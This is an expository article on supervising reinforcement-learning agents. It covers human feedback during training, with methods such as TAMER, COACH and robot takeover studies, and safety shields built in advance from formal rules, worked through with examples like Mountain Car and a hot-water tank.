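# Supervising Reinforcement-Learning Agents: Human Feedback During Training and Rules Written in Advance

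## Learning by trial and error, and the two ways to supervise it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent or the learner, takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts comes to choose higher-scoring actions more often. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to robots, board games, stock control, driving and the fine-tuning of language models.

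Without supervision, a learner will try actions that nobody wants, and it may take a very long time to find the useful ones. People can supervise training by watching the learner and correcting it as it goes, or by writing down before training starts which actions are required and which are forbidden.

### A car in a valley

A standard small example is a car at the bottom of a valley with an engine too weak to climb straight out. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a page in the documentation of a library of test environments, gives the details. The *state* is the car's position (between −1.2 and 0.6) and its velocity (between −0.07 and 0.07). The learner has three *actions*: accelerate left, accelerate right, or do neither. After each action the velocity changes as follows:

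new velocity = old velocity + 0.001 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

The push is −1, 0 or 1, depending on the action. The 0.001 is the strength of the engine and the 0.0025 is the strength of gravity. Halfway up the right-hand slope, at position 0, the cosine is 1, so gravity subtracts 0.0025 from the velocity at every step, while the engine can add only 0.001. Full throttle to the right never gets the car to the flag at position 0.5. The car has to reverse up the left-hand slope and rock back and forth until it has enough speed.

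The *reward* is the number the learner receives after each action. Here it is −1 for every step, so a quick climb scores better than a slow one. The learner's *policy* is its current way of choosing an action in each state. To improve the policy, the learner has to *explore*, which means trying actions other than the ones that look best so far. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a very simple scheme in which the learner picks a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value.

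The usual mathematical form for all this is a Markov decision process:

M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the probability of each next state given the current state and action, R the reward function, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner looks for a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

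### Why a reward alone is often too little

An attempt at Mountain Car ends after 200 steps if the car has not reached the flag, so every failed attempt scores −200, even a near miss. The scores give no information about where the flag is until the car first reaches it by luck. Zhang and colleagues use a harder case, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, as their running example. Points in the game are so rare that it was a standard test of exploration for years. Even when a reward arrives, the learner still has to work out which of many earlier actions led to it. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) list this difficulty among the reasons for using human help.

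Harmful actions are a different and arguably worse problem. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid of squares with a goal worth +1 and pits of lava worth −200. The penalty is accurate, but an unsupervised learner receives it only by falling in. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) adds that penalties don't guarantee safety after training either, because a learner that always takes the action it rates highest may still choose an unsafe one. A fall in a simulated grid does little harm, but an unsafe action on a road may be a *catastrophe*, an outcome that the overseer deems unacceptable even once, including at the start of training.

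Somebody also has to write the reward function. Metz and colleagues think that in many real problems this is as hard as solving the problem.

### Four places where supervision can enter

A supervisor can block a learner's actions before they take effect. Abel and colleagues did this in a taxi game by preventing the learner from dropping off its passenger anywhere except at the destination. This restriction made a large part of the possible states unreachable, and both learning algorithms they tried collected more reward over the same number of attempts.

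A supervisor can also let the learner choose an action and then replace it with another. On a physical robot, this usually means that a person takes over the controls, steers the robot out of trouble and hands control back. A shield, which is a program that people build from formal rules, also works by removing or replacing actions.

Supervision can change the reward instead. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) recounts an experiment called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated agent learns to bake a cake while a person watches. If the agent leaves out the eggs, the person can immediately give it a negative reward. Designers can also change the reward in advance. In the paper's example, an agent on a simulated bicycle learned faster because it received a bonus for riding towards its goal.

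Bonuses carry a known danger, which is that the learner may collect them and neglect the task. The standard remedy is to choose some function φ that assigns a value to every state, and to pay a bonus of

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′. Take γ = 1 for simplicity. Over any closed loop the gains and losses in φ cancel, so riding in circles earns nothing. Abel and colleagues cite the general result that bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged.

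Finally, a supervisor can label behaviour afterwards. Zhang and colleagues describe a trainer who watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Such choices can train a reward model, which then scores behaviour in the person's place. In other methods, the supervisor supplies actions. *BEE* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes DAgger as an imitation method in which an always-available expert gives the right action for states the learner has visited, and contrasts it with successors in which a takeover happens only when a person's judgement or a risk budget triggers it. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out that the right action can be hard to give, because learners reach states that a competent person would never enter.

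Only removing or replacing an action can stop the learner from taking a harmful one the first time it tries, because a changed reward comes after the action and a label comes even later.

The literature uses other names for these places, and uses them inconsistently. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) distinguishes reward shaping, value shaping, decision biasing and policy shaping, but also uses "policy shaping" for all four together. Bignold and colleagues use the same term for forcing the learner to take a recommended action.

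### A person or a program in the same place

None of the four places requires a human being. Abel and colleagues give the cleanest account of why, using what they call a protocol program, a piece of code that sits between the learner and the environment. They treat the learner as a function L that takes the current state s and the latest reward r and returns an action. The human advisor is another function, H, whose inputs and outputs can be of any type. The protocol program has the same inputs and output as L, so an engineer can put it wherever L stood, and inside it the engineer can call L and H in any order:

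- With no supervision, the program returns L(s, r).
- With the human in full control, it returns H(s, r).
- To change rewards, it replaces r with H(s, r) and then calls L.
- To remove actions, it asks L for an action. If the action is on the barred list, the program withholds it, gives L the same state again with a bad reward, and asks for another.
- To train in simulation, it runs L in a simulator until H declares the learner ready.

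Suppose the learner in the lava grid stands beside a pit and tries to step in. The program doesn't send the action to the environment. The learner receives its old square as its next state and a reward of −200 or lower, with no sign that anybody intervened, and becomes less likely to try the step again.

The method is "agent-agnostic" because it treats the learner as a black box and so works with any learning algorithm. As a result, the learner cannot query the advisor about the states where it is least certain, and the advisor cannot adapt the advice to what the learner has already learned. Labels given afterwards work with this method only if the learner receives them as rewards. Training the learner to copy a labelled action, as DAgger does, requires access to the learner's internals.

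Abel and colleagues consider an advisor with a rough estimate of each action's long-run value, never wrong by more than some amount β. The protocol removes every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The best action always survives, since at worst its estimate is β too low and a rival's is β too high. A bad action can also survive, but its true value is at most 4β below the best action's. The threshold allows a gap of 2β between the estimates, and the error in each action's estimate can add up to β more. Abel and colleagues state the result as a bound on the learner's whole policy, which is too strong. Their proof covers one action at a time, and a learner that loses 4β at every step will fall much more than 4β behind overall.

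In their experiments H was always a program because, they explain, a real person would have had a huge amount of work and would have slowed training unacceptably. Their main test used Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, with a heavy penalty added for moving the paddle above a speed limit. Code blocked one learner's speeding actions, while the other learner had to learn from the penalty. After 400,000 actions the two performed almost equally well, but the unblocked learner's total reward over the whole run was around five times worse. This is decent evidence, though from a very simple game, that blocking helps a learner avoid heavy penalties during training. The experiment did not test whether a person could have blocked speeding that reliably through 400,000 actions.

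### Advice during training, rules before it

If a person or a program can fill any of these roles, it is more useful to classify guidance by when it is produced. Bignold and colleagues distinguish *interactive* assistance, which the source can give repeatedly while the learner trains, from *planned* assistance, which the source gives in full at a set time.

A *human advisor* supervises interactively, by watching the learner during training. The advisor can judge an action already taken (*evaluative feedback*), recommend the next one (*informative advice*), or block or replace the learner's action (an *intervention*). The advisor can react to what the learner does and does not have to anticipate everything. But according to Bignold and colleagues, somebody has to observe constantly and decide what is relevant.

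The planned source of supervision is a set of *action rules*, written before training, that require or forbid certain actions under given conditions. Bignold and colleagues describe a robot-soccer experiment in which the defenders started with two rules: if you are not near the ball, move closer, and if you are near it, do something with it. That team did better than one that started with nothing. Such rules are called a *specification* when they are written in a formal language that a computer can check.

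A hand-written reward function also exists before training starts, but it works differently from a rule. The learner weighs rewards against each other, so it may take a path that risks the lava if the reward for reaching the goal is large enough. An enforced action rule removes the action regardless of the reward. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a safety specification is independent of the learning objective, so engineers can change the objective without changing the specification.

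Mistakes also play out differently, as the car in the valley shows. "Always accelerate towards the flag" sounds like good advice to anyone who has not watched the car, and as an enforced rule it makes the task impossible. Put the same bad idea into the reward, as a bonus of the form above with φ equal to the car's position, and it may slow the learner down, but rocking back and forth is still the best policy and the learner can still find it. (A sound rule for this car would be to accelerate in whichever direction it is already moving.)

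A middle ground between a human advisor and rules written in advance is for a person to give advice during training and a program to go on applying it afterwards. In the simplest version, Abel and colleagues' program records each action the human has blocked and blocks it automatically from then on, so in a small world the human can stop supervising once the learner has attempted every catastrophic action once. Large worlds have too many states to list, but a model trained to imitate the advisor can take over there. *CueLearner* (2025) presents imitation as the more scalable choice because the model can also give guidance in states the teacher never saw. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training physical robots, a learned program decides when to intervene, which action to substitute and when to return control, and the human is only a backup.

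### Attention, trials and the unforeseen

Three measures matter in choosing between these sources. *Human attention* is all the time people spend on supervision, including watching, correcting, and writing and revising rules. *Sample efficiency* is how few environment steps the learner needs to reach a given performance level. *Adaptivity* is how well a source of supervision handles situations nobody foresaw. An advisor who can see which states the learner reaches before giving advice has an advantage in adaptivity, at least while the advisor is paying attention.

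Human attention is the one that researchers most often measure badly, because interventions are easy to count and time is not. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a supervisor as

B = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches of control between robot and person, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the time the person spends acting. L can be large. The person may have to drop other work, walk over to the robot and work out what is going on. In their example, ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20 units of time, since every takeover involves a switch at both ends. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. The person performs twenty actions either way, but if a switch takes as long as 30 actions, the bills come to 620 and 140.

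The number of takeovers can fall while the hands-on work grows. In a simulated cloth-smoothing task, Hoque and colleagues' method needed fewer switches than the older method it builds on, but more actions from the supervisor. Which method burdens the supervisor less then depends on L. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which lets the supervisor set a budget for the number of interventions, therefore treats that number as a stand-in for total burden only when switching is slow. *I3L* (2026), on robots that move about and handle objects, separately reports the number of takeovers, the share of recorded frames under human control and the duration of control, which seems right.

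The formula also leaves out the time people spend watching. Hoque and colleagues note that many methods in which the human decides when to step in assume continuous monitoring. A person who watches for ten hours and intervenes three times has still spent ten hours. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term "human bottleneck" for the way fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long, and on how large a scale, a supervised robot can train. The formula leaves out the time spent writing rules too, so written rules seem to take no human time if only the hours after training begins are counted.

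## Supervising with a human advisor during training

Human supervision during training is a loop in which the learner acts, a person responds, and a program uses the response to update the policy. Before the loop can run, someone has to choose what kind of response the person gives, build an interface for it, and slow the task down enough for a person to keep up. While the loop runs, the program has to collect the responses and work out which action each one refers to before it can update the policy.

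### Choosing the signal, the interface and the pace

Evaluative feedback requires the least from the advisor. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a person can judge an action by its result without knowing how to solve the task. Informative advice requires the person to know the right action beforehand, but it carries more information. A yes or no is one bit, while a recommendation from among n actions is log₂(n) bits, or three bits if there are eight actions. They describe an earlier comparison with simulated advisors in which recommendations mostly helped the learner more than judgements did, whatever the accuracy of the advice. However, bad recommendations can keep the learner from ever trying the best action. A takeover requires the most from the advisor, who has to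 perform part of the task.

An advisor can give judgements or recommendations with just two keys on a keyboard, but steering a robot arm is harder. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) gave people two camera views of a simulated robot and a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions. They left out gripper rotation so that people could correct the robot in time.

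A simulated car can move too fast for a person to judge, so Bignold and colleagues gave their advisors half a second per step and let them adjust that time by 25%. Advisors also need behaviour they can follow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained agents in the video game Minecraft and had them always take the most probable action. The theory behind the method requires random sampling, but a trainer can't sensibly judge an agent that keeps switching between actions.

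### Matching each signal to an action

People respond some time after the action they are judging. The simplest remedy is to assume a fixed delay d and credit a response at step t to the action at step t − d. Arumugam and colleagues report that the original version of COACH, a method explained below, set d to six steps, or 0.2 seconds. In Minecraft, the right setting was one step, or just over a second. The best value depends on the trainer and the task, and a wrong value credits the response to the wrong action.

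People also respond rarely, and often to a whole manoeuvre. An *eligibility trace* spreads a response over recent actions. Let g be the small change in the policy's parameters that would make the latest action more likely. After every action the program updates a running total:

e ← λe + g

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. When feedback f arrives, the program changes the parameters by α × f × e, where α is the learning rate. If λ is 0.9, an action five steps before the latest one gets 59% as much credit (0.9⁵). A trainer can therefore praise a whole turn with one key press, though the praise also reinforces any blunder in the middle of the turn.

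### TAMER and COACH

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns a function Ĥ that estimates the signal a human trainer would give for each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train it to play Tetris, with about ten minutes of practice and about fifteen of actual training.

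Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, set out the update. Ĥ is a weighted sum of features that describe how an action changes the state. After a signal h, each weight changes by

α × (h − Ĥ) × (value of the feature)

which moves the next prediction closer to h. TAMER does not add up future rewards. It relies on the trainer to have considered the long-term consequences already, so the learner only has to maximize the next signal.

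This works well if "good" means the same thing throughout training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that its meaning changes with the learner's policy. They tracked the feedback people gave while watching ready-made policies that were good, average or bad, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) recounts. People tend to judge an action against the learner's recent behavior, so they praise a correct turn when it is new and praise it less once it is routine.

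Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves like this, the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is what it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. If going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 4, then for a learner that chooses at random, V is 7 and going left has an advantage of 10 − 7 = 3. Once the learner goes left 90% of the time, V is 9.4 and the advantage falls to 0.6, and when it always goes left, the advantage is zero.

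COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the trainer's signal in place of the advantage. An actor-critic method has one component that chooses actions, the actor, and another that scores them, the critic. In COACH the person is the critic. Leaving the trace aside, the parameters change by α × f × g, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that this converges to a local optimum when feedback depends on the policy in the way described, and they used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small mobile robot. (*Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes a different algorithm that is also called COACH.)

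### What happens when the praise stops

Suppose a learner has mastered action A, and TAMER's prediction for A is 0.8. The prediction for a poorer action, B, is still 0.3, because the trainer praised B early on, when most of what the learner did was worse. The learning rate is 0.5, and each action has its own weight. The trainer now stops praising A. If the program records silence as a signal of 0, the prediction for A falls to

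0.8 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.4

after one step and to 0.2 after two. B now has the higher prediction, so the learner drops an action it had mastered.

In a simple example of COACH, the learner has a single parameter θ and chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 2, this probability is 0.88, so g is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Praise would raise θ by 0.5 × 1 × 0.12 = 0.06. Silence would change θ by 0.5 × 0 × 0.12 = 0, so the learner would still choose A 88% of the time.

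This is a little unfair to TAMER, because the version Shah and colleagues describe skips the update when the trainer is silent. But weak praise causes the same problem. If the signal for A drops to 0.1, the prediction for A falls to 0.45 and then to 0.275, again below the prediction for B, whereas COACH still increases θ slightly. Arumugam and colleagues list this kind of forgetting as a known weakness of TAMER.

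One advantage of TAMER is that a good model of the trainer keeps supplying scores when the trainer doesn't, whereas COACH learns only from signals the trainer gives. To get more from each signal, Arumugam and colleagues store short windows of experience, each ending in a signal, and train on them repeatedly. They reweight each old action by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was taken. The ratio doesn't correct for the trainer's rising standards, so old praise for an action that is now mediocre still counts as praise. They also train the image-processing layers beforehand, without human feedback, and then keep them fixed. Their agents learned tasks in Minecraft from raw pixels in 10 to 15 minutes of interaction.

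### When COACH settles on the wrong policy

The convergence result for COACH assumes that feedback resembles an advantage, but a trainer may give another kind. Shah and colleagues also consider *reward feedback*, where the signal equals the immediate reward, and *policy feedback*, where it is 1 if the action matches the one the trainer had in mind and 0 otherwise.

COACH does not use the discount factor γ, which can lead it to the wrong policy under reward feedback. In an example from Shah and colleagues, the learner starts in the middle of five states. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so right is better whenever γ is below 0.6. At γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10. Without trace decay, COACH adds the rewards undiscounted, gets 14 for left and 10 for right, and goes left.

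Their fix, episodic COACH (E-COACH), multiplies each signal by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. The second reward on the left then counts as 5, and the learner correctly goes right. E-COACH also starts a new trace in every episode and drops λ. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges to a local optimum or saddle point under reward, policy and advantage feedback, assuming a consistent trainer. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, it did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback, as expected of a method that looks only at the next signal.

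It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The trace in COACH also shrinks the credit for later signals, so with λ = 0.5 the original algorithm would go right in the example too. But λ cannot give less weight to late steps in an episode than to early ones, which the discounted objective requires. Shah and colleagues say in their abstract that COACH can be sub-optimal under all three kinds of feedback, but they later accept the original convergence argument for advantage feedback. Their claim about policy feedback also looks doubtful, because in an episode of fixed length, matching the trainer's choice at every step gives the highest total with or without discounting. That leaves reward feedback, which they note people do not typically give.

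### Taking over the controls

With robots, the person more often corrects the learner by taking over, usually just by moving the controller. For two-arm tasks, Teegavarapu and colleagues used a second pair of arms that mirrors the robot's movements, so the person can take hold of them mid-motion.

The program then stores the correction as training data. *BEE* adopts its storage scheme from HIL-SERL, an earlier system for training robots. Every step goes into one memory, and the program copies the human-controlled steps into another. Each training batch draws half its samples from each memory, so a few corrections can have a large influence. BEE also keeps the action the robot's base model had proposed alongside the human's replacement. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) store a similar pair, the policy's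 action and the human's, only for the first step of each takeover, because a long takeover would otherwise fill the memory with near-duplicates.

The learner can use this data by imitating the human's actions, treating them as ordinary experience, or treating the takeover as a negative signal about whatever came just before it. Imitation makes sense only if the corrections are good.

### How accurate people are on the hill-climbing car

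Bignold and colleagues used the car in the valley to measure the accuracy of human signals. Of twenty university students with no experience of machine learning, ten gave evaluative feedback and ten gave informative advice. After a five-minute introduction that included the solution to the problem, each student trained a learner for one episode. At every step they could press one of two keys or do nothing. For the feedback group, "yes" added 1 to the learner's reward and "no" subtracted 1. For the advice group, "left" or "right" made the learner take that action. Students stopped when they believed the learner had learned the task or when they were tired of advising. The best policy for this car is known, so the researchers could mark every key press right or wrong.

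Recommendations were almost twice as accurate as judgements, so the judgements could have been right only about half the time at best, roughly the same as chance. The students giving recommendations also responded at almost twice the share of the available steps.

The difference in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten people in each group (the p-value is about 2 in 100 billion). The evidence for a difference in how often people responded is weaker, with a p-value of 0.11. Bignold and colleagues call this difference significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146. That is the exact p-value of another of their results, and a threshold should not be based on the data it is used to test.

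The students understood the task, so ignorance probably didn't cause their bad judgements, and Bignold and colleagues suspect delay instead. A recommendation to go left that arrives one step late is probably still right, because the best action rarely changes from one step to the next. But a late "yes" gets applied to a different action, because an untrained learner chooses almost at random. The errors fit this explanation, since wrong recommendations clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while wrong judgements occurred throughout. A delay setting like the one in COACH might have corrected many of the wrong judgements. Recommending may also have been easier because a student could follow a simple rule for the car without assessing each step.

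The judgements were also mostly positive, at 66% on average and at least 57% for every participant. A learner praised for wrong actions may take longer to stop taking them.

### When people correct robots, and how well

The car has one known best policy and two useful actions. Robot arms are more complicated, and three projects from 2026 studied the corrections people give them.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervise a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to grade the robot and the people.

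When people took over, the robot had made no recent progress toward the goal, but its actions at that moment were about as good as at other times. A model based on recent progress caught 61% of takeovers in test data, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions. However, only 17.5% of the progress model's alarms were correct, so most of the timing remains unexplained. The study's protocol describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If participants were told to do this, the instruction may have produced part of the finding.

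The corrections were poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps remained in the task after a person's action and divided this by the number that would remain after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations that people gave from the start of a task. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before. Still, the person's action scored better than the robot's in most corrections (52% to 70%, depending on the participant). Some of the mismatch arose because the person and the learner approached the task differently, for example by grasping an object from opposite sides. All of these figures depend on an imperfect learned estimate of the distance to the goal.

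Q-OIL, their method, therefore treats a correction mainly as a hint about where to explore. It adds a bonus b to the reward for every human-controlled step and imitates the human only lightly. A bonus like this can backfire, because reinforcement learning passes value backwards to the actions that led to a good state. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 0.5, the mistake that provoked a takeover would gain 0.45, and the learner could come to prefer mistakes that end in rescue. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates and training them towards different targets:

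- task estimate: r + γ × (task estimate at the next step)
- optimistic estimate: r + b + γ × (task estimate at the next step)

The policy follows the optimistic estimate. But both targets use the task estimate for future value, so the bonus is confined to the human's step. The bonus fades out automatically as takeovers become rare.

On a physical arm, with one person supervising three tasks, Q-OIL reached success rates 10–50% higher than other methods with almost 30% less human effort. Two harder tasks needed two arms: putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket and pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. Q-OIL completed the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 70%, compared with 0% and 30% for a method combining imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning. With Q-OIL, the person controlled 18% of training steps on the first task and 11% on the second, compared with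 25% and 24% with the other method. The coffee results come from only ten attempts per method, so the gap on that task is uncertain.

### Which parts of a correction to trust

Q-OIL gives every corrected step the same bonus, but BEE starts from the observation that one correction can be reliable in some respects and haphazard in others. On a task that involved plugging in a phone charger, human corrections to the seven joints of one robot arm varied about three times as much on the least consistent joint as on the most consistent one. The robot uses a pretrained vision-language-action model to propose movements from camera images and a written instruction, and a second program learns to adjust these proposals.

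BEE trains a model to predict both the human's correction and its spread σ on each dimension of the action. The policy then has to keep the average of

(policy's action − predicted human action)² / σ²

below a fixed limit. Suppose σ is 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another. A deviation of 0.3 adds 9 to the sum on the first joint and only 1 on the second. The policy stays close to the human where people agree and follows the reward more freely where they don't.

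BEE averaged a 91.2% success rate across three physical tasks and one simulated task. RLT, a method that uses corrections without distinguishing their parts, reached 57.5% with the same amount of robot data, though with three times the data it caught up on the phone charger, at about 97%. People also took over less often with BEE on all three physical tasks, and about equally often on the simulated one. The most useful test replaced the separate limits with a single overall one. This made no difference on the phone charger, where success was already near its ceiling, but success dropped sharply on hanging up a snack packet, so distinguishing between joints seems to matter on a hard task. However, consistent corrections can still be wrong, and BEE would treat an operator who always makes the same mistake as fully reliable.

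### Bad stretches inside successful runs

Corrections also make it harder to assign credit. Suppose a robot starts well, goes wrong, and succeeds after a person rescues it. If the only reward comes at the end, ordinary training passes that reward back over the whole run. With a discount factor of 0.98 per step, an action fifty steps before success gets 36% of the final reward, whether it helped or was the mistake that made the person take over.

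Liu and colleagues' method, PACT, tries to find the bad stretch and reduce its credit. It first trains a progress model on 20 demonstrations per task, assuming that progress in each demonstration rises evenly from 0 to 1. In a later run, a drop in predicted progress of more than 0.045 within four steps marks the start of a bad stretch, and three consecutive rises mark its end. If there is no recovery, the stretch runs up to the takeover. PACT then compares the learner's value estimates for the policy's action and the human's action at the moment of takeover. If the policy's action has the higher estimate, PACT subtracts the difference from the training targets in the bad stretch. Steps near the end of the stretch get the full penalty, while the first step gets about 5% of it, because early actions are less likely to have caused the trouble. A separate term pulls the policy towards the human's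 action and away from its own.

On five tasks with a physical arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. Humans controlled 32.3% of steps with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. Success improved most on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, rising from 10% to 62.5%. The stretches that PACT flagged also looked worse by an independent measure. The arm's direction differed from the nearest demonstration by 64° to 83° in those stretches, compared with 39° to 55° elsewhere.

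Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is crude. HIL-SERL overestimated the value of actions in the bad stretches on all five tasks, while PACT underestimated it on all five, with a larger error than HIL-SERL's on four. PACT's underestimation may be harmless, because the error is measured against a return that includes the human's rescue and therefore overstates how good the preceding actions were.

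A bigger worry is PACT's assumption that the human's action is always better than the policy's. In the data from Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human's action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections. PACT's penalty is also largest where the value estimate disagrees most strongly with the human, which will include some cases where the human is wrong. Anyone planning to use PACT should first check a sample of the operator's corrections.

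## Writing action rules before training and enforcing them

A rule written before training has no effect until somebody turns it into a program that can check an action before it is carried out. The work has six steps:

1. List what must never happen.
2. Express each item in quantities that the program can observe.
3. Model how the environment can respond to each action.
4. Compute which actions are safe in each situation.
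5. Attach the result to the learner.
6. Test it.

People do most of these steps, but a computer does the fourth. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to build a shield this way for a reinforcement learner. One of their examples, a hot-water tank, is small enough to work through by hand.

### From a list of accidents to a specification

The tank holds 100 litres. The learner controls the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also hold each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

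Alshiekh and colleagues write these requirements in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about sequences of time steps. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
- G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

The third formula requires a valve that is closed now and open a second later to stay open for the two seconds after that. The fourth formula is the same rule for closing.

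All four are *safety* rules, meaning any breach shows up after a finite number of steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. A shield of this kind cannot enforce "the car eventually reaches the flag", which is not a safety rule because a car that hasn't reached the flag after an hour may still get there.

The formulas can use only quantities that the program can measure. For the tank, three readings are enough: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. For a simulated car that had to avoid walls, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moves 3 pixels and turns by at most 7.5° per step, so a right-angled turn takes 12 steps and carries it about 23 pixels closer to the wall, well within the 60-pixel margin. For the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, Alshiekh and colleagues took the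 depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, while the learner had only the screen images. A real machine would need a sensor for each of these.

### Solving a game against the worst case

The model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an *abstraction*, describes what can happen without giving probabilities. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and a closed valve lets in nothing, while users draw between 0 and 1 litre per second. The abstraction can be coarse, and this one leaves out heating, but it has to include everything the real tank can do.

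A program then combines the rules and the abstraction into a game between a controller, which sets the valve, and an imaginary opponent, which picks the worst inflow and outflow that the abstraction allows. The controller wins if it never breaks a rule. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can keep to the rules forever, whatever the opponent does. To find it, the program starts with every state that breaks no rule. It deletes any state in which the opponent can force the game out of the set, and repeats this until no such states remain. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

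The tank's game has 602 states, but simple arithmetic is enough to find the limits, taking levels in whole litres. The worst case for overflow is 2 litres coming in every second and nothing going out. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the controller has lost at 98 litres, because the tank may reach 100. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, the controller has already lost at 96 litres, because the level may rise to 98 with a second still to go. Opening the valve at 94 litres can therefore lead to a losing position one second later, with the tank at 96 litres and two seconds still to go.

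The shield therefore has to forbid opening the valve at 94 litres, even though the limit is 6 litres away and the next second can add only 2. Opening it at 93 litres is safe because the level can reach at most 99 before the valve may close again. Similarly, the tank must hold at least 4 litres before the valve closes, because the valve must then stay closed for three seconds, in which up to 3 litres can drain away.

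| Valve now, free to switch | Levels at which it may be open next | Levels at which it may be closed next |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 93 or below | 2 or above |
| Open | 97 or below | 4 or above |

When the tank holds between 4 and 93 litres, the shield enforces only the three-second rule, and the learner is otherwise free to look for the most energy-efficient way to run the heater. Alshiekh and colleagues' program built the tank's shield in less than a second.

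### Before the learner or after it

A shield can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces any unsafe action the learner proposes. It blocks the same actions in either position. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple method for converting one kind of shield into the other.

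The shield's placement affects what the learner learns. Suppose the learner proposes opening the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The learner receives a reward for keeping the valve closed, but it also needs a score for the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the proposal, as Abel and colleagues' program did in the lava grid, or giving it the reward that the replacement action earned. With the second option, proposing "open" at 95 litres has the same result and reward as proposing "keep closed", so the learner may go on proposing it forever. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

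A learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. The learner can then update its estimates for the action taken and for every unsafe action it listed. In a small grid with a moving opponent, only the learner that submitted three actions and received no penalties found the best path. This result comes from a single grid, but it is a reason to try training without penalties first.

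A shield placed before the learner requires access to the code that chooses actions, but one placed after it works without that access, even on a system that has finished training.

### What learning needs in order to converge

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that shielding preserves convergence because the environment and the shield together form a new Markov decision process, in which each state combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes therefore converges on this one too. It finds the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

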